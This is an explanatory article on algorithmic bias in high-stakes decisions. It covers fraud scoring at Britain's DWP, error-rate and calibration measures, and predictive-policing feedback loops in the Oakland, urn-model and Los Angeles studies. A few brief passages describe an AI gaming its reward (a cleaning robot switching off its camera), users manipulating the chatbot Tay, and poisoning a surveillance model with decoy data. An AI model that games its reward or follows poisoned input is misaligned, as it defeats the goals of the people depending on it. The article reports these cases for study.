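# Algorithmic bias in machine-learning systems: sources of error, documented cases and risks in high-stakes decisions

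## What algorithmic bias is and how a trained model makes decisions

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage that a computer system imposes on some groups of people more than on others. The groups may be defined by race, sex, age, nationality or disability. Governments and companies use computer systems to help decide who gets bail, a loan, a job interview or extra medical care, and whom to investigate for fraud. Researchers have written about bias in these systems since at least the 1990s.

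Most of the systems now in dispute rely on machine learning. Programmers have a computer derive the rules for a decision from records of past cases, rather than writing the rules by hand. The resulting formula is called a model.

### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a benefits office wants to train a model to catch fraudulent claims before it pays them. Its training data are records of 50,000 claims from earlier years. Each record contains features, which are facts the office knew when the claim came in, such as the declared rent, the age of the bank account and the number of recent changes of address. Each record also has a label, the outcome the model should predict, which is 1 if an official recorded the claim as fraudulent and 0 if not.

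Training searches for a formula that turns the features into numbers close to the labels. One old method, least squares, minimizes the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where xᵢ is the features of claim i, yᵢ is its label and r is the formula. The formula's output, r(x), is the claim's score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that the ideal score is the share of frauds among all claims with features x. A claim that scores 0.3 resembles past claims of which three in ten were labelled 1, which doesn't prove anything about the person who filed it.

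The system turns scores into decisions using a threshold, the score above which it flags a claim. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a person has to judge because the data cannot supply it. If a wrongful flag does harm c₁ and a missed fraud does harm c₂, then flagging a claim with score p is worthwhile when p × c₂ is larger than (1 − p) × c₁, which gives a threshold of c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. An office that thinks a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a missed fraud should flag only claims that score above 0.8.

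If a new claim scores 0.83, the system holds the payment and puts the file in an official's queue. The official reads the file, may ask for a tenancy agreement, and then pays or refuses the claim. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can affect the official's decision.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for an advance on the first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record published in December 2025, the model's features come from the claim, its label comes from the outcomes of past advances, and its output is a probability of fraud. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP does not show the employee the score or disclose that the model made the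 referral. It also mixes in requests from a random control group, which serves as a baseline for judging the model. DWP reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk.

### Two meanings of "bias"

A clerk who types too fast will sometimes enter a rent of £650 as £560 and sometimes do the reverse. These errors are random, so over thousands of claims they roughly cancel out. A form that converts weekly wages to monthly ones by multiplying by five overstates income every time. This error is systematic, and processing more claims will not cancel it out. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines statistical bias as systematic error, a sense of the word that implies no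 blame.

In law and ordinary speech, "bias" means unfair disadvantage. A model can be biased in this sense without being biased in the statistical sense, and vice versa. A model that overestimates everyone's fraud risk by two percentage points is statistically biased, though it treats no group worse than another. If a model instead underestimates the risk by one point for 800 people and overestimates it by four points for the other 200, its average error is zero. A statistician who looked only at the average would find no bias, even though the 200 people would face extra suspicion.

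*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) reserves the word "bias" for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly. By this definition, a systematic error with no unfair result is not bias, and neither is a one-off injustice. The definition is narrower than the one at the head of this section, and it includes a moral judgment. People who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about whether a system is unfair, which is a reason to establish the measurements first.

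### One thousand claims

Suppose the hypothetical office scores 1,000 claims from people in two groups, A and B, and an unusually thorough investigation then establishes the truth about each claim.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Honest, flagged | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Honest, not flagged | 684 | 126 | 810 |
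| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 884 of the 1,000 people, or 88%. Its accuracy is 94% for group A and 68% for group B, and the overall figure is closer to group A's because that group is four times as large. Overall accuracy is also misleading because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 900 people, more than this one, but would catch no fraud.

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. Here it is 10% in both groups (80 of 800 and 20 of 200), so a difference in actual fraud cannot explain the differences in error rates below. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome who are wrongly flagged. It is 5% in group A (36 of 720 honest claimants) and 30% in group B (54 of 180). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. It is 20% in group A and 50%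 in group B. The model therefore makes both kinds of error at a higher rate in group B, which makes up a fifth of the claimants but receives 60% of the wrongful flags.

A "positive" prediction is bad for the person being assessed in fraud detection, but in hiring it usually means an offer, so a false negative is the error that hurts the applicant. This difference often confuses readers of the literature.

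Error rates start from what people did and count the flags. Calibration starts from the score: a model is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. With only two possible results, flag or no flag, the check is simple. Of the flagged claimants in group A, 64% had committed fraud. In group B it was 10 out of 64, about 16%. An official who gave every flag the same weight would go badly wrong about group B. (When base rates differ, a calibrated model will generally have unequal error rates, which is the conflict behind the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants.)

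Group B's false negative rate is based on only 20 people, and 10 errors out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors who compare a single rate like this with a fixed limit raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

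US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Disparate impact means that a rule disadvantages a protected group even though it is neutral on its face. A common test comes from federal hiring guidelines, which Schwartz and colleagues cite. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, agencies will generally take that as evidence of adverse impact. In the table, the size of the gap depends on which outcome is compared. The model leaves 87.5% of group A and 68% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.78, which is just under the four-fifths threshold. It flags 12.5% of group A and 32% of group B, so group B's rate is more than two and a half times as high.

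Group rates can also fail to show that an individual was wronged. US disability law protects the individual, and a test may screen out one applicant because of an impairment even when disabled applicants as a whole score well.

### Why deleting the trait does not settle the matter

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for another. Developers often choose proxies deliberately because they cannot measure the thing they care about. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of past arrests as part of a measure of "criminality" and distance from the workplace as a sign of suitability for a job. Using distance this way may count against applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

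Other proxies arise unintentionally. *Classification* gives the example of visiting Pinterest, which once correlated slightly with being female, but far too slightly to identify anyone's gender. A browsing history contains many such weak clues, and a model can combine them to make a good guess at a person's gender. If gender helps predict the label, a model trained without it can still infer much of it from the other features.

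The DWP model may be an example of this. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's own fairness assessment, found that the model referred non-UK nationals to officials more often than UK nationals. Yet nationality is apparently not an input. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees EU citizens' rights in the UK, says it was assured of this by confidential material (IMA, 2026). Presumably another feature, or a combination of features, accounts for the difference.

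The higher referral rate does not by itself prove error. Officials refused referred requests from the two nationality groups at equivalent rates, which is roughly what a calibrated score would produce. The results by age are harder to defend. The model referred people in some age groups more often than 35-to-44-year-olds, and those referrals were less often correct. DWP judged the concerns minimal and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. Neither of DWP's two measures, the referral rate and the share of referrals that officials upheld, is a false positive rate. DWP could test only age among the nine protected characteristics in the Equality Act, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its questions about the others, so the assessment provides no evidence either way on race, for instance.

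### Two ways to sort the causes

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out an early and influential classification of bias by when it arises, which Friedman and colleagues summarise. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the software, including its designers' attitudes. Technical bias comes from the design itself, as when the layout and lengthy instructions of punch-card voting systems led less-educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users or their circumstances have changed. For example, American teaching software that rewards competition can disadvantage pupils from a more cooperative culture. In the benefits office, old prejudice about whom to investigate would be pre-existing bias, a database that forces every household into "single" or "couple" would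 be technical bias, and problems that arise after a new population starts to claim would be emergent bias.

Schwartz and colleagues, writing for NIST, classify bias by where it occurs. Systemic bias occurs in institutional procedures that favour some groups, with or without conscious prejudice. Statistical bias occurs in data and computation, typically because a sample does not represent the population. Human bias occurs in people's mental shortcuts. For example, a NIST news release describes how a person's neighbourhood can affect how likely the authorities are to consider them a suspect.

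Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories only partly match NIST's. Their "pre-existing bias" covers both an institution's habits and a designer's prejudices, which NIST classifies separately. NIST also pays more attention to the people who read a system's output. This matters for remedies because NIST criticises organisations for defaulting to technical fixes, and a fix such as rebalancing the training data does not address an official's habit of trusting every flag.

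### What raises the stakes

A high-stakes decision is one that can deprive someone of liberty, income, health care, work, legal status or life. People made biased decisions of this kind long before computers, and a model may well make fewer mistakes than the officials it assists. But a flawed model applies the same flaw to every case in the country, so it can harm far more people than one prejudiced official with a single caseload. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the DWP model profiled around one million people in a year. The model's real error rate is unknown, but at the invented table's rates, a million claims would yield 90,000 wrongful flags.

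Outsiders have little chance of working out how the model reaches its decisions, because DWP withholds its architecture, its training data and how often it is used under the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. A fraud team has an obvious motive for this, since fraudsters could use a list of features to learn what to fake. The secrecy also prevents honest claimants from finding out which fact in their file looked suspicious, or correcting it.

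A decision given without a reason is harder to appeal, because the person has nothing specific to argue against. US lenders must send a notice when they refuse credit, and Schwartz and colleagues cite these notices as an example of combining an explanation with a way to appeal. DWP claimants can appeal against the official's decision in the ordinary way, but there is no separate appeal process for the model. Hiding the score from the official is a sensible guard against automation bias, but it means the official cannot explain why the system selected the claim. The harm from this system has some limits. By DWP's figures, the median delay for a referred request that an official then approves is one day, and a claimant can apply again after a refusal, whereas a person in custody or being deported has fewer chances to correct a mistake.

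### Kinds of evidence

No single study could establish whether the hypothetical fraud model is biased, why, and how to fix it. Theory and simulation can show that a mechanism is possible. For instance, they can show that an office that investigates only flagged claims will train its next model on an unrepresentative sample, creating a feedback loop. Other methods are needed to measure how often this happens in real offices. In a laboratory test, researchers control the inputs. They might run a paired test, submitting two claims that are identical except for the claimant's apparent nationality, and attribute any consistent difference in score to that change. However, real claims may not resemble the test claims.

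Official records show what happened to actual claimants, although a gap between groups in the records can have several causes. Inquiries and court cases can reveal what officials knew, how they used the output and how this harmed particular people. They usually begin because something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how common such failures are. Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice measure whether the official at the end of the process corrects the model or follows it. Trials of remedies compare results with and without a change to the data, the model or the procedure to find out whether it reduces the harm and what else it affects.

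## Osoba and Welser's argument and their simulation of policing

In *An Intelligence in Our Image* (2017), Osoba and Welser argued that a system that learns from data takes on the data's faults, and that people are slow to notice because they think of computers as neutral. The RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, published the report for officials in fields such as criminal justice, public works and welfare. Most of it reviews cases that others had documented. Its one new piece of evidence is a simulation of policing in which two groups commit crime at the same rate, but the police record a growing share of the crime in one group.

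Osonde Osoba, an engineer, told Education Week (2017) that AI researchers had long dismissed questions of bias because they were not "engineering concerns". He thought this was acceptable when algorithms ran commercial toys, but not once governments applied them to public policy.

### How a neutral procedure inherits bias

An algorithm treats the same input the same way every time, and Osoba and Welser begin by arguing that people easily mistake this consistency for objectivity. They mention a city that defended its policing software by saying it used "multi-variable equations" instead of subjective human decisions. Equations applied to skewed records will consistently give skewed answers. Osoba and Welser admit that human decisions have comparable biases, but they worry that it is harder to say who should answer for a decision when a machine had a part in it.

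Osoba and Welser then distinguish two ways in which a program can be correct. A tax program is correct if it applies the tax code, which a tester can check. A learning system can pass every such test and still behave badly, because its behaviour also depends on what it learned. Their example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016. The code worked, and extensive testing in controlled settings had raised no concerns. Twitter users then discovered that Tay learned from what people wrote to it and got it to make a series of offensive statements.

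Osoba and Welser use the term "data diet" for the data that a system learns from. IBM's Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, began to swear after its engineers gave it the contents of Urban Dictionary, an online collection of slang. Osoba called this "food poisoning" in *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018), a RAND commentary he wrote alone. The weakness is hard to remove because it comes from the systems' ability to change their behaviour when the data change, which is also what makes them useful.

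The next step is what the two authors call the paradox of artificial agency. There is too much data for people to sort by hand, so designers let systems find patterns with little supervision. One might expect this to take human prejudice out of the process. But people produced the data, through their searches, their hiring decisions and their arrests, and a system with little guidance has little else to go on. The more autonomously it learns, the more of their habits it is likely to pick up, good and bad. (It is only a paradox to someone who expected autonomy to bring neutrality.)

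Bias can also come from the people who commission a system. The same RAND report describes SABRE, a flight-booking system sponsored by American Airlines, which listed the company's own flights on the first page even when competitors had cheaper or more direct ones. Training data explains much algorithmic bias, but cleaner data would not have removed this one because SABRE did not need to learn it from data.

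The last difficulty is that social questions often have no agreed right answer. Everyone can see the error when a model labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, but whether a search engine should complete a person's name with an ugly rumour depends on norms, which are vague and differ between cultures. Osoba and Welser compare policing with drilling for oil. An oil company can sensibly concentrate on areas where it has already found oil, but a police force that concentrates on areas where it has already found crime may be acting unfairly, because people expect enforcement to be proportional to the crime that each group commits. The system then has to meet a social standard as well as find offenders, and improving one can worsen the other.

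### Their technical causes and remedies

The report adds four technical causes. Models make more errors about groups with few examples in the data. Training pushes a system to increase a score called a reward, and the system can exploit a badly written one. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might switch off its camera. Cultural differences can look like misconduct, as when social networks flagged real names that did not fit Western conventions. Finally, other data can act as a proxy for a trait removed from the dataset, as a ZIP code does for income.

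Osoba and Welser propose statistical remedies, such as constraining a model to treat groups more equally, which usually makes it less accurate, or designing systems that can show what caused a decision. To show why causes matter, they cite *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a death-penalty case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1987. A careful study of sentencing in Georgia had found that race multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3 in otherwise comparable cases. The court upheld the sentence because the study did not show that race had affected McCleskey's own case. Osoba and Welser also propose educating the public, telling people when an algorithm was used in a decision, and making design teams more diverse.

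Osoba and Welser advise policymakers to favour audits of results. They argue that avoiding algorithms altogether is probably impossible and that reading a modern system's code may explain very little. An auditor can instead examine whom the system selects and judge it by the consequences, as people judge each other by their actions. They also want "a healthy dose of regulatory restraint", because any rule would have to put somebody's values into the system and it is unclear whose. In the 2018 commentary, Osoba doubted that top-down regulation was feasible or desirable, and favoured disclosure and a right to appeal to a human.

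An audit of an algorithm's results has to compare them with a right answer, which may not be available. In policing, the obvious comparison is the crime record, which the police themselves produce.

### False data and domestic security

Osoba and Welser (2017) extended the argument to security in *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work*, which RAND published that December. They used structured brainstorming among RAND staff, which is a reasonable way to collect dangers that nobody has yet been able to observe, but it cannot show how likely any of them is.

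One of these dangers is that an adversary could feed false data to a surveillance system. Suppose the system learns from past data what normal traffic near a border looks like, and alerts officers to anything unusual. A smuggler could send empty trucks along a disused road every night for a month, until the system treated night trucks as normal, and then send a full one. Or someone could stage suspicious activity around an innocent group to waste the agency's attention. Twitter users had already manipulated the chatbot Tay in a similar way for fun.

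Domestic security agencies watch the state's own citizens, and errors can lead to searches and arrests. The data can also be skewed without an adversary tampering with it, because an agency that watches one neighbourhood more closely than another will collect more evidence about it, even if the two are identical.

### Two groups with the same crime rate

*An Intelligence in Our Image* simulates this last case. The population has two groups, which could be districts, sexes or any other categories, and both commit crime at the same rate. The police cannot find every crime, and their chance of detecting a given offence depends on how much attention they pay to each group, which the simulation calls vigilance. They start by watching one group more closely. After each round, the system updates vigilance from the enforcement records, raising it where the police have recorded more activity. Over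 20 rounds, the two groups' enforcement rates diverge.

Osoba and Welser point out that the process creates its own justification. Each round adds arrests to the record of the more closely watched group, and these arrests look like objective evidence for watching that group even more closely. The system is in a feedback loop because its decisions shape the data it later learns from.

To see when the gap widens, suppose Eastside and Westside have the same population and the same amount of crime. The police have 100 patrols a week, and each patrol records an average of 0.2 crimes wherever it goes. Under an old allocation that nobody has reviewed, 60 patrols go to Eastside and 40 to Westside. In the first week, the police therefore record 12 crimes in Eastside and 8 in Westside.

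Under a proportional rule, each district gets the same share of patrols as its share of recorded crime. Eastside has 12 of the 20 recorded crimes, or 60%, so it gets 60 patrols again. Under a different rule, the police move five patrols each week to whichever district recorded more crime.

| Week | Patrols, proportional rule (East / West) | Crimes recorded | Patrols, chasing rule (East / West) | Crimes recorded |
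|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 12 / 8 | 60 / 40 | 12 / 8 |
| 2 | 60 / 40 | 12 / 8 | 65 / 35 | 13 / 7 |
| 5 | 60 / 40 | 12 / 8 | 80 / 20 | 16 / 4 |
| 9 | 60 / 40 | 12 / 8 | 100 / 0 | 20 / 0 |

The proportional rule preserves the original gap forever, while the chasing rule widens it until Westside appears to have no crime. If the police sent every patrol to the district with the higher record, Westside would appear crime-free in the second week. The total is 20 recorded crimes a week in every case, so a police chief who watched only the total would see nothing wrong. An auditor who compared patrols with recorded crime under the proportional rule would find that they matched exactly, at 60% each.

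The two groups in Osoba and Welser's simulation diverge, so the rule must amplify differences, as the chasing rule does. Osoba and Welser liken their rule to "broken windows" policing, a strategy of strict enforcement against minor disorder. They published neither the equation nor the parameter values, so readers cannot tell how much weaker the updating would have to be before the two groups' lines ran parallel.

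A simulation like this can refute the claim that software must be fair because it only follows the crime records, since one consistent counterexample is enough. It also shows that a difference in enforcement records does not prove a difference in crime. To find out whether this happens in a real city, and how much, researchers need real records, a real algorithm and some independent measure of crime.

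### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), had used all three in a study published in the magazine *Significance* in 2016. They tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. Its makers adapted it from a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes and gives each box n a predicted crime rate at time t:

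λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's baseline rate, and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each crime raises the prediction temporarily, with θ setting the size of the effect and ω how quickly it fades. The formula does not include race or any other information about the residents. But it uses recorded crimes as its measure of crime and cannot account for any difference between the two.

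Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm Oakland's recorded drug crimes. For their independent measure, they used a national health survey on drug use and census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* reports that estimated drug use was spread widely across Oakland, while the police had recorded most drug crime in a few neighbourhoods with many poor and minority residents. According to a column from the American Mathematical Society, these neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to the same places. According to Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and other groups at about one and a half times the white rate.

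A second run added feedback by giving targeted boxes an additional 20% chance of newly discovered crime. The algorithm's predictions for those boxes rose relative to the rest of the city because it could not account for the extra policing that had uncovered the additional crimes.

This was a simulation. Motherboard reported that Oakland's police turned the technology down, and critics objected that PredPol did not offer predictions of drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. Isaac also cites correspondence from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the software could predict.

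Another objection is that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. This makes the map plausible as a rough estimate. The feedback result does not depend on the map's accuracy, because extra discoveries in the targeted boxes would raise the predictions whatever the true pattern of drug use.

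### The urn model

A simulation's results depend on the numbers chosen as inputs. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn of coloured balls to prove what happens in a simplified version of the problem. Red balls represent recorded crimes in district A, and black balls represent recorded crimes in district B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

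If crime is equally common in both districts, the police never learn this. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance and follows a beta distribution determined by the number of balls of each colour at the start. The average final share equals the initial share, as under the proportional rule. An urn that starts with six red balls and four black ones therefore ends up 60% red on average, but a single run could easily end anywhere from about 30% to 86% red.

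Small real differences in crime rates make matters worse. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair division would give B 11/21 of the patrols, or 52%. When the urn is evenly split, B supplies 52% of the new balls, which raises its share above half. When B holds 60% of the balls, it supplies 62% of the new ones. B's share of new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so that share keeps growing, and in the long run B receives all the patrols.

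If each district starts with 500 records, B's share would typically reach two-thirds only after about 1.5 million records. The share shifts faster if the system discards old records, because each new one then counts for more. When Ensign and colleagues removed 1% of the balls each day and used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, the urn converged over 1,000 simulated days on sending every patrol to the district with the most crime. In one comparison, the two districts began with 609 and 7 recorded incidents. Their estimated rates of drug use were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, which would have justified sending only 61% of patrols to the first district.

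As a correction, the same paper proposes that the system ignore a larger share of the crimes police discover in a district the more often they visit it. In the example of Eastside and Westside, it would keep 40% of Eastside's 12 records and 60% of Westside's 8, which leaves 4.8 for each. The prediction software doesn't need to change, because the correction only filters its input. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, predictions from filtered data fluctuated around the right division of patrols, whereas those from unfiltered data varied wildly from run to run.

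The correction relies on the generous assumption that an officer who visits a district discovers crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop more people per hour in Eastside than in Westside, the records remain skewed after filtering. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail.

### Crimes that police discover and crimes that victims report

Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police. It enters the records when an officer finds it, so the number of recorded offences depends heavily on where officers look. Isaac cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. Householders, by contrast, usually discover burglaries themselves and may report them whether or not a patrol was nearby.

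Police can also generate records by repeatedly visiting the same people. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, recounts a case from Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office kept a list of people it expected to commit crimes. Deputies checked on them more than 12,500 times, and each check was another opportunity to record an offence. At least one in ten of those listed were minors, many with only one or two earlier arrests.

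Reports from victims weaken the loop considerably. The urn model has a formula for a mixture of the two kinds of record. District A's long-run share of patrols is

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

where λ* is A's true share of crime and κ is the combined weight of the reported crimes divided by the weighted difference between the districts' discovered crimes. Take the rates of 10% and 11% again and give both kinds of record equal weight. Then κ is 0.105/0.005, or 21, and A receives 46.4% of patrols when its share of crime is 47.6%. Without victims' reports it would eventually receive none. With the wider difference in the Oakland data, the busier district would get about 66% of patrols instead of 61%. Ensign and colleagues stress that an error remains, which is true, but in these cases it is a modest one. Their simulations of PredPol are less reassuring, since the algorithm still appeared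 vulnerable to runaway feedback with a large number of reported incidents.

The formula also assumes, incorrectly, that victims report crime equally often everywhere. In American survey data that Isaac cites, people reported about 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police, and non-white victims were less likely to report than white ones. Policing also affects how often people report crime. Researchers estimated that after police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have.

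Lum cites such differences to argue that every police dataset misrepresents crime in some way, so her conclusion holds for citizens' reports as well as arrests. She is right about the general problem, but the error in citizens' reports may run in the opposite direction. If residents of a neighbourhood distrust the police and stop calling, its recorded crime falls, and software trained on those reports will send fewer patrols there. The residents would then be more likely to suffer from neglect than from excessive policing.

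### The trial in Los Angeles

PredPol's founders had data from an experiment with real patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests during a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, and were asked to patrol them when they had time. Either the algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random each day, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so the algorithm worked mostly from crimes that victims had reported.

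The racial composition of arrests was nearly the same under both methods. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The total number of arrests did not differ significantly in any division. These results are evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more discriminatory than they already were.

The division totals are weaker evidence about the boxes themselves, because only about 6% of arrests on algorithm days happened inside them, and even a strong effect there would hardly show in the totals. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood (after an adjustment for the number of days) and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's choice of places with more crime. Consistent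 with this, arrests per reported crime were about the same under both methods in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower under the algorithm in Foothill.

The Black share of arrests within Southwest's boxes rose from 70% to 76%. With so few arrests, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The test across all three divisions found no significant difference by race, but with a sample of this size it could have missed a fairly large one.

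The trial did not test the feedback loop that Osoba and Welser described. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and thefts, so the extra arrests would mostly not have entered its data. The trial also compared the algorithm with an analyst who used the department's own information, so it would have found no difference if both sent too many patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their results cannot show whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and they expect less favourable results from systems that predict from arrests or from crimes that police pursue at their own discretion.

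### What PredPol predicted in practice

The Markup obtained PredPol's actual predictions after the website Gizmodo found them on an unprotected server. Its reporters analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and compared the targeted neighbourhoods with census data. In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In Salisbury, Maryland, the median neighbourhood was about 26% Black, but the most-targeted ones averaged at least 51%. In 27 places a higher proportion of low-income households lived in the most-targeted areas. Across all neighbourhoods the correlations were weaker, with a median of 0.16 between the number of predictions and the Black population.

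These figures show who would have received more patrols, but not whether the patrols were out of proportion to crime, because The Markup had no measure of crime independent of the police. PredPol's chief executive defended the targeting as protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Lum and Isaac could try to answer that argument for drugs because health surveys measure drug use, but no similar neighbourhood survey of burglary exists to compare with PredPol's maps.

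The reporters also looked for an effect on arrests. In the eleven police departments that supplied usable data, the arrest rate in a predicted area was about the same on days with and without a prediction. If predictions were setting off a runaway loop through arrests, one would expect a higher rate on days with a prediction. But most departments refused to provide records, and hardly any showed whether officers had followed the predictions, which they would have had to do for a loop to start.

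PredPol had earlier evidence of unequal targeting from one of its founders. The Markup reports that in 2018 a team led by that founder calculated what the algorithm would have done in Indianapolis. Latino residents would have experienced two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity that made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, saying it would take protection away from the areas with the most victims, and did not send the study to its police clients.

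It is uncertain how much accuracy there was to lose. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reporters checked 23,631 predictions that the same company, since renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported, a success rate below 0.5%, and for burglary the rate was 0.1%. The analysis covered only locations that the police had not patrolled, so patrols cannot have prevented the missing crimes. A low rate is expected when each prediction covers one small box during one shift, and the fair comparison is with boxes that a person would have picked. In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did.

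## How errors enter through data, labels and model design

A model may treat a group badly for reasons other than uneven policing. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two colleagues who notice similar faults. One colleague's model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She suspects that the training data includes too few female cases, and the model improves when she adds more. The other's model for rating job applicants from their CVs seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds more women to the data, but the model does not improve because its labels are ratings that people gave to earlier applicants, and the new records carry the same kind of rating.

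Suresh and Guttag sort the causes of harm by the stage at which they arise, and a remedy for one cause may not fix another. Historical bias arises when data accurately reflect an unjust world. Representation bias comes from a sample that leaves people out, and measurement bias from features or labels that are poor proxies. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones, and learning bias from training choices that widen gaps in performance. Evaluation bias comes from testing on unrepresentative cases. Deployment bias comes from using a model for a purpose it was not built for, as when courts use a reoffending score to help set sentence lengths.

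### Too few records, or the wrong ones

The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n records is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the benefits office has 9,000 records from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 10% of the claims in each are fraudulent. The standard error is 0.32 percentage points for group A and 0.95 for group B, three times as large because group B has a ninth of the records. Estimates for the smaller group are less precise even when the sample mirrors the population, as Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* about a group that makes up 5% of the population.

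Many samples do not represent the population. Data from smartphone apps include too few old and poor people, and medical data may cover only patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to screen. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, is widely used to train image-recognition systems. About 45% of its photographs came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Models trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph came from India or Pakistan.

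A developer who finds a gap between two groups will want to know whether more records would close it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that arises because a different random sample would have produced a different model. Statistical bias is the error from a formula too rigid to fit the group, and noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available features. Variance shrinks as the number of records grows, so the developer can check for it by training the model on larger and larger samples and plotting the gap in error between groups. Bias should fall with a more flexible formula. If the gap remains after both changes, the likely cause is noise, and the developer needs features that provide more information about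 the group.

Chen and colleagues used census records of 32,561 Americans to test whether more training data would narrow the gap in error rates between men and women. Their model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%. But they estimated from fitted curves that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. More detailed job categories might have reduced these errors.

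A group's size alone does not determine how accurate a model is for that group. The same researchers used a model to predict deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%.

### Old decisions and changed circumstances

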